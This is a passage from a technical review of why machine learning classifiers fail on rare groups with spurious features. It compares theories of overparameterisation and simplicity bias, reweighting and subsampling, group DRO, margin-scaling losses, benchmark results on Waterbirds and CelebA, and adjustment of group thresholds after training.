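Maity and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using a different model. They study regression, where the output is a number. For an input x with d entries, the output is β₀·x plus noise in the minority and β₁·x plus noise in the majority. The inputs have the same distribution in both groups, so x can't be used to tell which group an example belongs to.

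The fitted model is linear in N random features, and when N exceeds n it is the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly. Both theories thus rely on the smallest norm. Maity and colleagues measure the minority's risk, the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and β₀·x. They let N, n and d grow together at fixed ratios and show that the risk approaches

F_β² B* + F_δ² M₁* + F_βδ M₂* + τ² V*.

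Here F_β is the length of β₀, F_δ is the length of δ = β₁ − β₀, F_βδ is the inner product of β₀ and δ, and τ² is the noise variance. The starred quantities depend on the ratios N/d and n/d and on the random features, and M₁* and M₂* also depend on the majority's share. The B* term is the error the model would make in recovering β₀ even if there were no majority. The two M* terms come from the majority pulling the fit towards its own function, and the V* term comes from the noise.

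As N/n rises above 1, the total falls or stays level for every majority share and every angle between β₀ and β₁ that they plot. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that overparameterisation always improves minority performance. The formula is exact, but they infer its trend from plotted curves, so they have not proved that the improvement always occurs.

They had first tried ordinary linear regression, where the model's size is the number of input entries d. There the minority's risk can rise with size. If the two groups follow the same function, the risk for d greater than n is

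s(1 − n/d) + τ² / (d/n − 1),

where s is the squared length of β₀. With s = 10 and τ² = 1, it rises from 6.0 when d is twice n to 9.1 when d is ten times n. Maity and colleagues found this unsatisfactory because it did not match the experiments of Pham and colleagues, and they moved to random features, which let the model grow while the problem stays the same size. That is a sensible reason to change models. It also means that the new theory's agreement with those experiments is weak evidence for it, since they turned to it after the linear one disagreed. And the rise in the linear model isn't really about minorities, because it appears when the groups are identical.

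In a classification simulation with 400 training examples, 200 input entries and a 95% majority, larger models always had lower error on the majority than smaller models. On the minority, larger models had lower error than smaller ones when the angle between β₀ and β₁ was acute, and higher error when it was obtuse.

### Which assumptions flip the sign

| Model | What grows | Effect on the minority |
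|---|---|---|
| Classification with core, spurious and noise features, groups upweighted | noise features | worse |
| Regression on random features, ERM | random features | better or no worse |
| Linear regression, strong signal, groups alike | input entries | worse |
| Classification on random features, ERM, acute angle | random features | better |
| Classification on random features, ERM, obtuse angle | random features | worse |

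One difference is the range of model sizes. Sagawa and colleagues compare large models with models too small to fit the data, while Maity and colleagues draw their conclusion from models with N greater than n, all of which fit the data. Error due to noise peaks just above that threshold (in the linear formula, τ² / (d/n − 1) grows without limit as d approaches n), so a larger model can easily improve on one near the threshold. Both results can hold for the same data if minority accuracy is high with a small upweighted model, low at the threshold and slightly higher beyond it.

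The measure of error also matters, because squared error can fall without any gain in classification accuracy. Suppose the two groups follow exactly opposite functions and the model's prediction for the minority moves from −0.6 times the right value to −0.1 times. The squared error falls by more than half, from 2.56 to 1.21 times the square of the right value, but a classifier that takes the sign of the prediction would still be wrong every time. Maity and colleagues offer another partial explanation for the gap between their regression and classification results, which is that signal strength relative to noise is hard to set separately in classification.

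The angle between the groups' rules connects the two theories. In the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues, the best linear rule for the majority alone weights each core feature by 1/σ²_core and each spurious feature by 1/σ²_spu. The best rule for the minority alone reverses the sign of the spurious weights. The angle between these two rules is obtuse exactly when r is greater than 1, and small models beat large ones in those simulations only when r was at least 1. The match may be partly coincidence, because the set-ups differ in upweighting and other ways. But it suggests that the theories share a condition, and that a larger model hurts the minority in classification when the rule that works best for the majority is wrong for most of the minority.

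Maity and colleagues warn practitioners not to treat model size as a remedy, even where their theory supports using large models, because error on the minority can fall as the model grows and still be high.

### Simple features first

Both theories describe the trained model and assume its features are fixed in advance. Real networks learn their features during training, usually simple ones first.

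An experiment by Shah and colleagues in 2020 separates this tendency from memorisation. As *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. The digit and the vehicle each predicted the label perfectly, so neither rule left any exceptions to memorise. The networks' predictions still depended entirely on the digit, and larger networks, regularisation and combining several networks did not change that. The number of exceptions therefore cannot explain why the networks preferred the digit.

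*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, cites experiments in which networks first learned how the classes differ on average, then how features vary together, and only later more intricate patterns. It also suggests that networks may favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that the frequent patterns in natural data may happen to be simple. Both explanations have the same implication for a rare group, because a background that matches the label in 95% of the images is both simple and frequent.

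Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, weigh simplicity against exceptions by the length of the shortest description of the data, which consists of a rule plus whatever is needed to record the labels given that rule. Suppose the bird rule takes 1,000 bits more to write down than the background rule and has no exceptions, while the background rule fails on 5% of the images and each exception takes 10 bits to record. The background rule then gives the shorter description up to 2,000 images, and the bird rule beyond that. In their partly synthetic tests, networks moved from simple spurious features to complex ones as this trade-off predicts.

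This account and the smallest-norm argument imply different effects of adding more data of the same kind. In the model of Sagawa and colleagues, the memorisation each rule requires grows in proportion to the data, so doubling every group still favours the spurious rule. But if the core feature is complex but accurate, doubling every group should eventually favour it.

The optimiser also affects the strength of the bias towards dominant features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more similar rates. The task was to recognise digits in images with an added pixel that was a misleading clue to the label. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was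 bright. The bias helps a minority whenever the dominant feature is the core one.

### The first steps of training

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) calculate what happens to minority examples at the start of training. They assume that the network is extremely wide, so that its training follows a known equation, and that its score is the sum of a core part and a spurious part that share no weights. The strength of each part, β_c or β_s, determines how fast it learns, and α is the majority's share of the data.

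On average, the core part starts moving towards the right label at a rate of β_c/2. The spurious part moves towards the attribute at β_s(2α − 1)/2, where 2α − 1 is the majority's share minus the minority's. For minority examples the two parts push in opposite directions, so their margin (the label times the score) starts to change at the rate

½ [ β_c − β_s(2α − 1) ].

If β_s(2α − 1) is greater than β_c, the minority's loss at first rises above its starting value while the majority's loss falls. With the 95% majority of Waterbirds, this happens once the spurious feature is only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. If the two groups are the same size, training does not push up the weight on the spurious feature.

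In a second version, the strengths vary from example to example. A minority example with a faint background can then improve from the start, while one with a striking background gets worse. This could explain why a network classifies some minority examples correctly.

The result covers only an initial stretch of training of unspecified length. Under the same condition, their approximate formula for the next stage shows the minority's margin already beginning to curve back upwards. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of separate parts, which rules out any interference between the features. Fazla and Hashemi do show that the difference in speed is real. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its scores for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background levelled off much sooner than those for the bird.

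### A proof for a network that learns its features

Whether the core feature catches up later is harder to work out, because the features then affect each other. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a small network to the end of training. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two entries: +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third entry equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, which are the minority. Neither of the first two entries alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them, whereas the third entry is useful by itself.

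SGD trains both layers of the network on new examples at every step, so memorising them would not help. Even so, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, accuracy on the majority approaches 100% and accuracy on the minority approaches 0% as d grows. This happens with, up to minor factors, as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR if the third entry were uninformative.

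Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the third entry comes to have the same sign as the neuron's output weight.
2. The weights on the third entry then grow exponentially. The weights that encode XOR grow at a similar percentage rate, but the steady push they receive is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind.
3. For most of training, the network already scores majority examples correctly by a wide margin. Their loss is small and produces little further learning, which holds the XOR weights down.

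Theorem 1 of Sagawa and colleagues needed a tiny minority, and so does this proof. If λ stays constant as d grows, the minority's errors eventually become the main source of loss. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the weights on the third entry rose and then fell, several neurons began to encode XOR after about 500 steps, and the network ended up classifying both groups perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they solve a simplified version with a single neuron. The XOR weight overtakes the spurious one after a time of about

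log(√g / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)g), where g = log((1 − λ)/λ)

and w₀ is the XOR weight at the start of this stage. With w₀ = 0.01, the time is 13 units for a 10% minority, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%. A rarer minority can thus delay the core feature for so long that training ends first.

Memorisation may make the delay permanent. In the simulations, new minority examples keep arriving, and the network can reduce its loss on them only by learning XOR. A network trained on Waterbirds is instead trained repeatedly on the same 56 images of waterbirds on land. Once it has memorised them, their loss is close to zero, so they no longer train it to rely on the bird. No one has yet proved this for a network that learns its features from a fixed training set.

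With a large λ, XOR and the third entry ended up in separate sets of neurons, and the spurious neurons remained even after the network had learned XOR. A new last layer could give the XOR neurons more weight, which is how LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest deep feature reweighting works. With a vanishing λ, the XOR weights grow only slightly from their tiny starting values, so a new last layer would have very little XOR signal to use.

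## Rebalancing the training data: weights, subsampling and margins

Upweighting and subsampling both make rare groups count for more in training. Subsampling does this by discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. The two methods are equivalent with unlimited data, but in a classifier that fits every training example, upweighting gradually loses its effect while subsampling keeps it.

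### Why weights stop mattering

Suppose a linear classifier has one core feature, one spurious feature and 11 training examples. In the table, a positive value favours the right label and a negative value the wrong one.

| Training example | Number | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird, usual background | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden bird, usual background | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear bird, unusual background (the minority) | 1 | 2 | −1 |

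An example's score is c times its core feature plus s times its spurious feature, and the classifier gets the example right if the score is positive. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest c² + s² that gives every example a score of at least 1. This means s ≥ 1 for the hidden bird and 2c − s ≥ 1 for the minority example, so the solution is c = 1 and s = 1. The nine clear birds on usual backgrounds score 3, well above the minimum, so they do not affect the solution. Counting an example ten times only repeats its constraint, so weights cannot change the solution either.

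Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this classifier whenever the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The first term keeps growing, so it eventually determines the direction of w, and the predicted labels depend only on that direction.

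The effect of a weight fades because the scores grow too. For a score m well above zero, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight k gives

k e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log k)),

which is the loss on an example whose score is lower by log k. A weight of 10 is thus a fixed subtraction of 2.3. That is a lot when scores are near zero and very little when they are large.

The next table shows s/c, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight, for the 11 examples. Training starts from c = s = 0, with a step size of 0.01 and the loss summed over the examples. The middle rows use an approximation that is accurate for large t. A weight of 10 makes the minority example count as much as the ten majority examples together.

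| Training steps | s/c, no weighting | s/c, minority example weighted by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 100 million | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 |

A new minority example with a less distinct bird might have a core feature of 0.85 and a spurious feature of −1. The upweighted classifier classifies it correctly after 100,000 steps but misclassifies it after 100 million, although its training error is zero at both points. The change is very slow, as Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t.

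Their theorem covers unweighted training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended it to any weights between 1/M and M, for some fixed M. The limit and the 1/log t rate stay the same, and the weights affect only the constant multiplying the rate. Their bound on the distance to that limit is smallest when the weights are concentrated on the examples that determine the maximum-margin solution, and they recommend such weights because training then converges faster. In the toy dataset, that would mean giving three quarters of the weight to the hidden bird. Faster convergence doesn't help there, because the resulting classifier relies on the background.

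The limit also depends on the loss and the optimiser. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that gradient descent need not approach the maximum-margin classifier if the loss falls too slowly as scores grow. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can also have a different limit.

### Weights in deep networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the effect of importance weights also fades in commonly used deep networks, which no theorem of this kind covered at the time. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

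The experiment used 17 weightings, with a majority vote over nine runs for each. On average, 82% of the weightings gave a test image the same label. Among networks with the same weighting but different random initialisations, the figure was 78%. The majority vote removes some random variation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the choice of weighting clearly had little influence by the end of training.

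The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton used Adam, when they flipped 5% of the training labels, and when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. In another experiment, they removed images from one class and weighted the loss to compensate, but the weights did not undo the resulting change in the network's predictions. None of these tasks had a misleading attribute. The best evidence for tasks that do is the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, in which upweighting barely helped models that fit every training image.

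Stopping training early is one of three conditions that preserve the effect of weighting the training data. BERT's predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights, but developers usually fine-tune it for three or four. Many networks in practical use must therefore have stopped training while the weighting still mattered.

A penalty on the size of the network's parameters can also help preserve the effect of weighting. It keeps the scores from growing without limit, so a fixed subtraction of log k stays large in comparison. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, this penalty restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training but doesn't limit the scores, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the hidden values within each batch, also preserved some effect in a ResNet, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. They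 object that the influence of a weight then depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty, and that there is no principle for choosing that strength.

Weights also have a lasting effect when no classifier of the chosen kind can fit all the data, because the classifier must get some examples wrong and the weights affect which. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, the part of the solution that depends on the non-separable examples converges to a finite value set by the weights.

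### Subsampling

Discarding an example removes its constraint. Suppose we subsample the toy dataset to one majority and one minority example. In nine draws out of ten, the majority example we keep is a clear bird. The constraints are then 2c + s ≥ 1 and 2c − s ≥ 1, and the maximum-margin classifier has c = 1/2 and s = 0, so it ignores the background. In the remaining draw, we keep the hidden bird, and the classifier is as bad as before. Subsampling usually removes the examples that make the spurious feature worthwhile, but it does so by chance rather than by targeting them.

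The same argument applies to the larger model with noise features, but there it concerns how much the model has to memorise, because a smaller majority leaves fewer examples that the core feature fails to fit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore predicted in 2020 that subsampling would help large networks where upweighting had failed. On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsampled dataset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted model, a small network. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

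The 15.1% came from a network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA training images. The table shows how much data subsampling discards in each of the four benchmarks, calculated from the group counts.

| Dataset | Smallest group | Examples kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1,387 | 5,548 | 3.4% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 9,126 | 4.4% |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 224 | 4.7% |
| CivilComments (one identity attribute) | 12,731 | 50,924 | 18.9% |

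Subsampling also lowers average accuracy. In the same experiments, plain ERM had an average error of 4.6% on CelebA, less than half that of the subsampled network. On new photographs that resemble the training set, the subsampled network would therefore make more than twice as many mistakes overall, though far fewer on blond men.

Discarding data is harder to justify when the data cannot be separated. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) compares weighting with subsampling for a linear classifier that has fewer features than training examples, as is often the case when developers retrain only the last layer. If the rare class makes up 10% of the data, subsampling keeps a fifth of the examples, which leaves five times as many features per example. In the paper's theory and simulations, well-chosen weights gave lower error on the worse class than subsampling did,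 and the advantage grew as data became scarcer.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Upweighting fixes the weights before training starts, but the rarest group is not always the hardest. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise

max over g of (average loss on the training examples in group g).

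In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues published an algorithm that keeps a weight q_g for each group. Each step takes an example from some group g, multiplies q_g by exp(η × loss), and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then updates the network on that example, scaled by q_g. Suppose η is 0.01 and two groups have losses that stay at 2 and 0.1. After 100 steps for each group, the ratio of the harder group's weight to the other's has grown by a factor of about 6.7. When both losses are close to zero, the multipliers are close to 1 and the weights hardly change, so the method behaves much like upweighting.

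A network with zero loss on every training example has already minimised both the average loss and the worst group's loss, so group DRO cannot reduce either further. The table gives worst-group test accuracies from the 2019 experiments.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, until the network fits its data | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
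| Strong penalty on parameter size | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO made no difference until a strong penalty or early stopping kept the network from fitting every training image. With either restriction, it more than doubled the worst-group accuracy. The same restrictions made ERM worse, because a network that cannot fit every image reduces its average loss most by fitting the common ones at the expense of the rare ones.

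The Waterbirds result under the usual settings doesn't fit this explanation. The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly, but group DRO gained 17 points there even though both networks labelled every training image correctly. Changing the group weights early in training may have altered what the network learned, and this change may have persisted after the weights stopped having a direct effect.

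Even a strongly penalised network can do much worse on new examples than on its training data, especially in small groups. On Waterbirds, the drop in accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This term makes the algorithm fit small groups more closely, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

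Ordinary upweighting also did well with a tuned penalty and stopping time. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM and 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The failure of weights is thus specific to networks that train until they fit all the training data. On MultiNLI, though, upweighting scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that fixed weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

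Better fixed weights might not have solved this. If the loss is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression, the group DRO solution always minimises the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. The 2019 paper gives an example with two data points in which the larger of the two losses is 0.6 under group DRO but 1.0 under any fixed weights.

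### Margins that grow with the scores

A weight fades because it amounts to a fixed subtraction from a growing score. A correction that multiplies the score does not have this problem. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine both kinds of correction in their vector-scaling loss. For an example with score m, again counted as positive when it favours the right label, the loss is

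ω log(1 + e^ι e^(−Δm)),

where ω, ι and Δ can differ for each group. Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι is an additive shift and Δ is a multiplicative factor. For large m the loss is close to e^(−(Δm − ι − log ω)). The shift and the weight are both fixed subtractions, so both lose their influence as m grows, but the factor Δ does not.

Their Theorem 1 makes this precise for linear classifiers with different factors for the two labels, and they extend it to groups. As the limit on the size of the classifier's weights increases, the solution approaches the smallest-norm classifier that gives each example a score of at least 1/Δ, whatever the values of ω and ι. Suppose the minority example in the toy dataset has Δ = 1/3 and all the others have Δ = 1. The minority constraint becomes 2c − s ≥ 3, and the solution is c = 2 and s = 1. The spurious weight is now half the core weight and remains so, and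 the classifier correctly labels the new example with the less distinct bird. It still uses the background, because the example with the hidden bird is still in the data.

On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set Δ to (n_g/n_max)^0.3, where n_max is the size of the largest group. This rule requires a margin about 3.5 times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, and about 2.4 times as large for landbirds on water. They trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs and measured accuracy after the last one, so early stopping did not help any method.

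| Loss | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Standard | 68.1% |
| Additive shifts only | 70.1% |
| Multiplicative factors only | 75.4% |
| Both (vector-scaling loss) | 76.7% |
| Group DRO | 75.2% |
| Group DRO with multiplicative factors | 79.9% |

The additive shifts gained 2 points, which is within the variation between runs, and the multiplicative factors gained 7. This agrees with the theorem, although its proof covers only linear models. Kini and colleagues did not tune the exponent of 0.3, so better results may be possible. Even so, 79.9% is well below the 91.4% that group DRO reached in 2019 with a tuned penalty and stopping time. Correcting the margins reduces the harm from fitting every training example, but on this dataset it seems better not to fit them all.

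Multiplicative factors also have a drawback at the start of training. When all scores are zero, Δ affects the gradient exactly as a weight would, so a small Δ makes the minority count for less at first, even though it eventually gives the minority a larger margin. The vector-scaling loss includes an additive shift because it can offset this early disadvantage, although the shift's effect eventually disappears.

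*Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a loss called logit correction. During training, it adds to each label's logit the logarithm of the corresponding group's estimated share of the data. For an image with a land background, this raises the landbird logit by log(3,498/56), or 4.1, relative to the waterbird logit, so the network must learn a larger difference to label a waterbird correctly. The paper presents this as a remedy for the equal margins that standard training produces. But the 4.1 is a fixed amount, so by the theorem it would make no difference in a linear classifier trained to the limit.

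The paper proves that, under mild conditions, minimising its loss maximises the average accuracy over groups. This guarantee applies to the true distribution of the data, not to a network that has memorised a finite sample. The method averaged 5.5 points above earlier methods that lack attribute labels. However, it also creates new minority examples by mixing existing images, which does change the constraints, so the gain may not come from the shifts.

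### Simple balancing against complex methods

Idrissi and colleagues tested how much more elaborate methods improve on plain balancing. They balanced either the labels or the groups, either by discarding examples or by sampling rare ones more often. Sampling rare examples more often has the same average effect as upweighting them. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, trains a second network with extra copies of the examples that a first network got wrong.

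| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Labels balanced by sampling | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Labels balanced by discarding | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Groups balanced by sampling | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
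| Groups balanced by discarding | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

On every dataset except MultiNLI, discarding examples until the groups were equal in size did about as well as group DRO, and it took 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39. Idrissi and colleagues attribute the exception to how rarely negation words occur. Completely removing a correlation that affects so few examples isn't worth losing 96% of the data. Group DRO can penalise the correlation less drastically and keep all the examples.

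Small differences in this table mean little. The three MultiNLI labels are almost equally common, so balancing them by discarding examples removes only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Training on the remaining pairs is practically the same as ERM, yet it scored 2.7 points lower.

The ERM row shows that earlier comparisons reported larger gains partly because their ERM baselines were weaker. Upweighting gained 24 points over ERM on Waterbirds in 2019, while balancing the groups gained only 2 to 4 points in the study by Idrissi and colleagues. Both studies used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, but Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes for every method, which probably explains most of ERM's improvement. That search requires group labels for the validation data, even when training doesn't use them.

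They also repeated the selection using only networks with a weak penalty and no early stopping. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points when groups were balanced by sampling and by 10.3 with group DRO, but by only 1.5 when groups were balanced by discarding examples. The maximum-margin argument predicts this pattern. However, accuracy also fell by 9.4 points with ERM, which uses no weights whose effect could disappear, so much of the decline must have another cause.

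When training stops early, balancing groups by sampling is similar to discarding examples from the larger groups, because many of those examples are never used. The best Waterbirds run that balanced groups this way stopped after three epochs. By then it had used each waterbird on land about 64 times, but only about 64% of the landbirds on land even once.

### When balancing the labels harms the worst group

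Balancing the labels by subsampling can shrink a group that is already rare. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds at random until the two labels are equally common reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, roughly the number of waterbirds on land. The correlation between bird and background remains. The risk is smaller on CelebA because blond men have the rarer label, so all of them stay in the data.

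This may explain why balancing the labels by discarding examples did worse than ERM on Waterbirds. This method did worse still on CivilComments, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that random discarding can leave too few examples of the worst group.

LaBonte and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that discarding examples to balance the labels can reduce worst-group accuracy on some datasets. But when they fine-tuned networks with standard settings, upweighting the rare label or sampling it more often could also make worst-group accuracy collapse. Idrissi and colleagues had seen a milder decline with more frequent sampling, where accuracy peaked early and then fell. Accuracy stayed fairly steady when they discarded examples instead.

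LaBonte and colleagues propose mixture balancing, which discards part of the larger class and makes up the remaining difference by sampling the smaller class more often. The larger class keeps more of its variety than if discarding alone were used, and the network trains on each example of the smaller class less often than it would with sampling alone. On some datasets, mixture balancing did better than either technique by itself.

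### Shifts inside the minority group

More recent methods have improved little on group DRO on the standard benchmarks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists group DRO at 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. The best results among the ten methods it compares are 90.8% and 91.0%. The 1.7-point difference on CelebA amounts to about three test photographs of blond men.

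In these benchmarks, each group's training and test examples come from the same source. Jo and colleagues changed this for the minority group. On CelebA, they trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. On Coloured MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, they rotated the minority group's test images by 90 degrees.

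Their own method extends group DRO by protecting against changes within each group. For every training example, it finds a small change to the hidden features h(x) that increases the loss, then trains on the changed features. The change can be at most ε/√n_g, so the limit is larger for smaller groups. On Waterbirds, the limit for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. The weights q_g work as in group DRO.

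| Worst-group accuracy | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | Jo and colleagues, original | Jo and colleagues, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| Coloured MNIST | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, original labels corrected | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

The original Waterbirds results use corrected labels because the usual version mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. With the usual labels, group DRO appeared to do better after the shift than before it.

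On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by almost 30 points when the shift introduced glasses, even though the groups and their labels stayed the same. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%. The new method's worst-group accuracy fell less, by 18 points. Jo and colleagues designed these shifts themselves, and the CelebA shift is extreme because the training data contained no blond men with glasses. The fall was much smaller on Waterbirds, which shows that its size depends on what the shift changes.

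Rebalancing cannot add variety that the minority examples lack. Even if 1,387 photographs of blond men have the same total influence on the loss as 71,629 of non-blond women, a network can still learn what blond men look like only from those 1,387.

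## Adjusting output scores: calibration and group thresholds

Rebalancing happens during training, but a developer can also adjust the scores of a finished network without changing its weights. This takes a modest set of held-out examples and very little computation. Some of these adjustments cannot change any predictions, but others can greatly improve accuracy on a rare group, provided that the network's scores already separate the two labels among images with the same attribute.

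### What each adjustment can change

With two classes, let z be the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit. The classifier usually predicts "waterbird" when z is above 0, and its predicted probability of "waterbird" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For an image with z = −1, that probability is 27%. Temperature scaling divides z by a positive constant T. Setting T = 2 raises the probability to 38%, but no T can raise it above 50%, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of z. Temperature scaling therefore leaves every group's accuracy unchanged.

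Platt scaling replaces the score z with αz + β, where α is positive. This moves the cut-off on the original score from 0 to −β/α, so predictions can change. Seo and Han (2025) write in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* that Platt scaling, like temperature scaling, does not alter predicted labels, but that is right only when β is zero.

In the table, a is the attribute of the image (land or water) and π_a is the share of waterbirds among training images with that attribute.

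| Adjustment | New score | Cut-off on the old score | Needs the attribute of each new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z/T | 0 | no |
| Platt scaling | αz + β | −β/α | no |
| Isotonic regression | any non-decreasing function of z | wherever the new probability crosses one half | no |
| Class offset | z + c | −c | no |
| Group threshold | z − t_a | t_a | yes |
| Platt scaling for each attribute value | α_a z + β_a | −β_a/α_a | yes |
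| Prevalence equalisation (of calibrated scores) | z − log(π_a/(1 − π_a)) | log(π_a/(1 − π_a)) | yes |

Seo and Han multiply each class's probability by a constant and predict the class with the largest product. This is also a class offset, because multiplying a probability by s has the same effect on the prediction as adding log s to the logit.

A class offset does not need the attribute at prediction time, but choosing the offset that maximises worst-group accuracy still requires group labels on the held-out examples.

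The examples have to be held out because an overparameterised network labels all its training data correctly. On those data, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, and a whole range of thresholds makes no errors, so they are of little use for choosing a temperature or threshold for new images.

None of these adjustments can reverse the order of two images with the same attribute. If a waterbird on land scores below a landbird on land, it will not score above the landbird afterwards.

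### Shifted scores and overlapping scores

Suppose the scores of waterbirds and landbirds on land backgrounds are normally distributed, with means of 0.5 and −3.5 respectively and a variance of 1 each. With the usual threshold of 0, the classifier gets 30.9% of the waterbirds wrong and almost none of the landbirds. The scores separate the two kinds of bird well but are too low for both, so lowering the threshold for land backgrounds to −1.5, halfway between the means, brings both error rates to 2.3%.

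If the landbirds' mean is instead −0.5 and the waterbirds' scores are unchanged, the waterbird error at a threshold of 0 is still 30.9%, and the landbird error is now 30.9% too. Lowering the threshold to −1 would cut the waterbird error to 6.7% but raise the landbird error to 69.1%. No threshold brings both errors below 30.9%.

If the scores of a group's positive and negative examples follow normal distributions with unit variance and means d apart, the lowest possible value for the larger of the two classes' error rates is Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, is Φ(d/√2). Changing the group's threshold or adding the same offset to all its scores does not change the AUROC.

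| | Shifted scores | Overlapping scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, waterbirds on land | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean score, landbirds on land | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Waterbird error at threshold 0 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Larger error at the best threshold | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| AUROC among land images | 0.998 | 0.760 |

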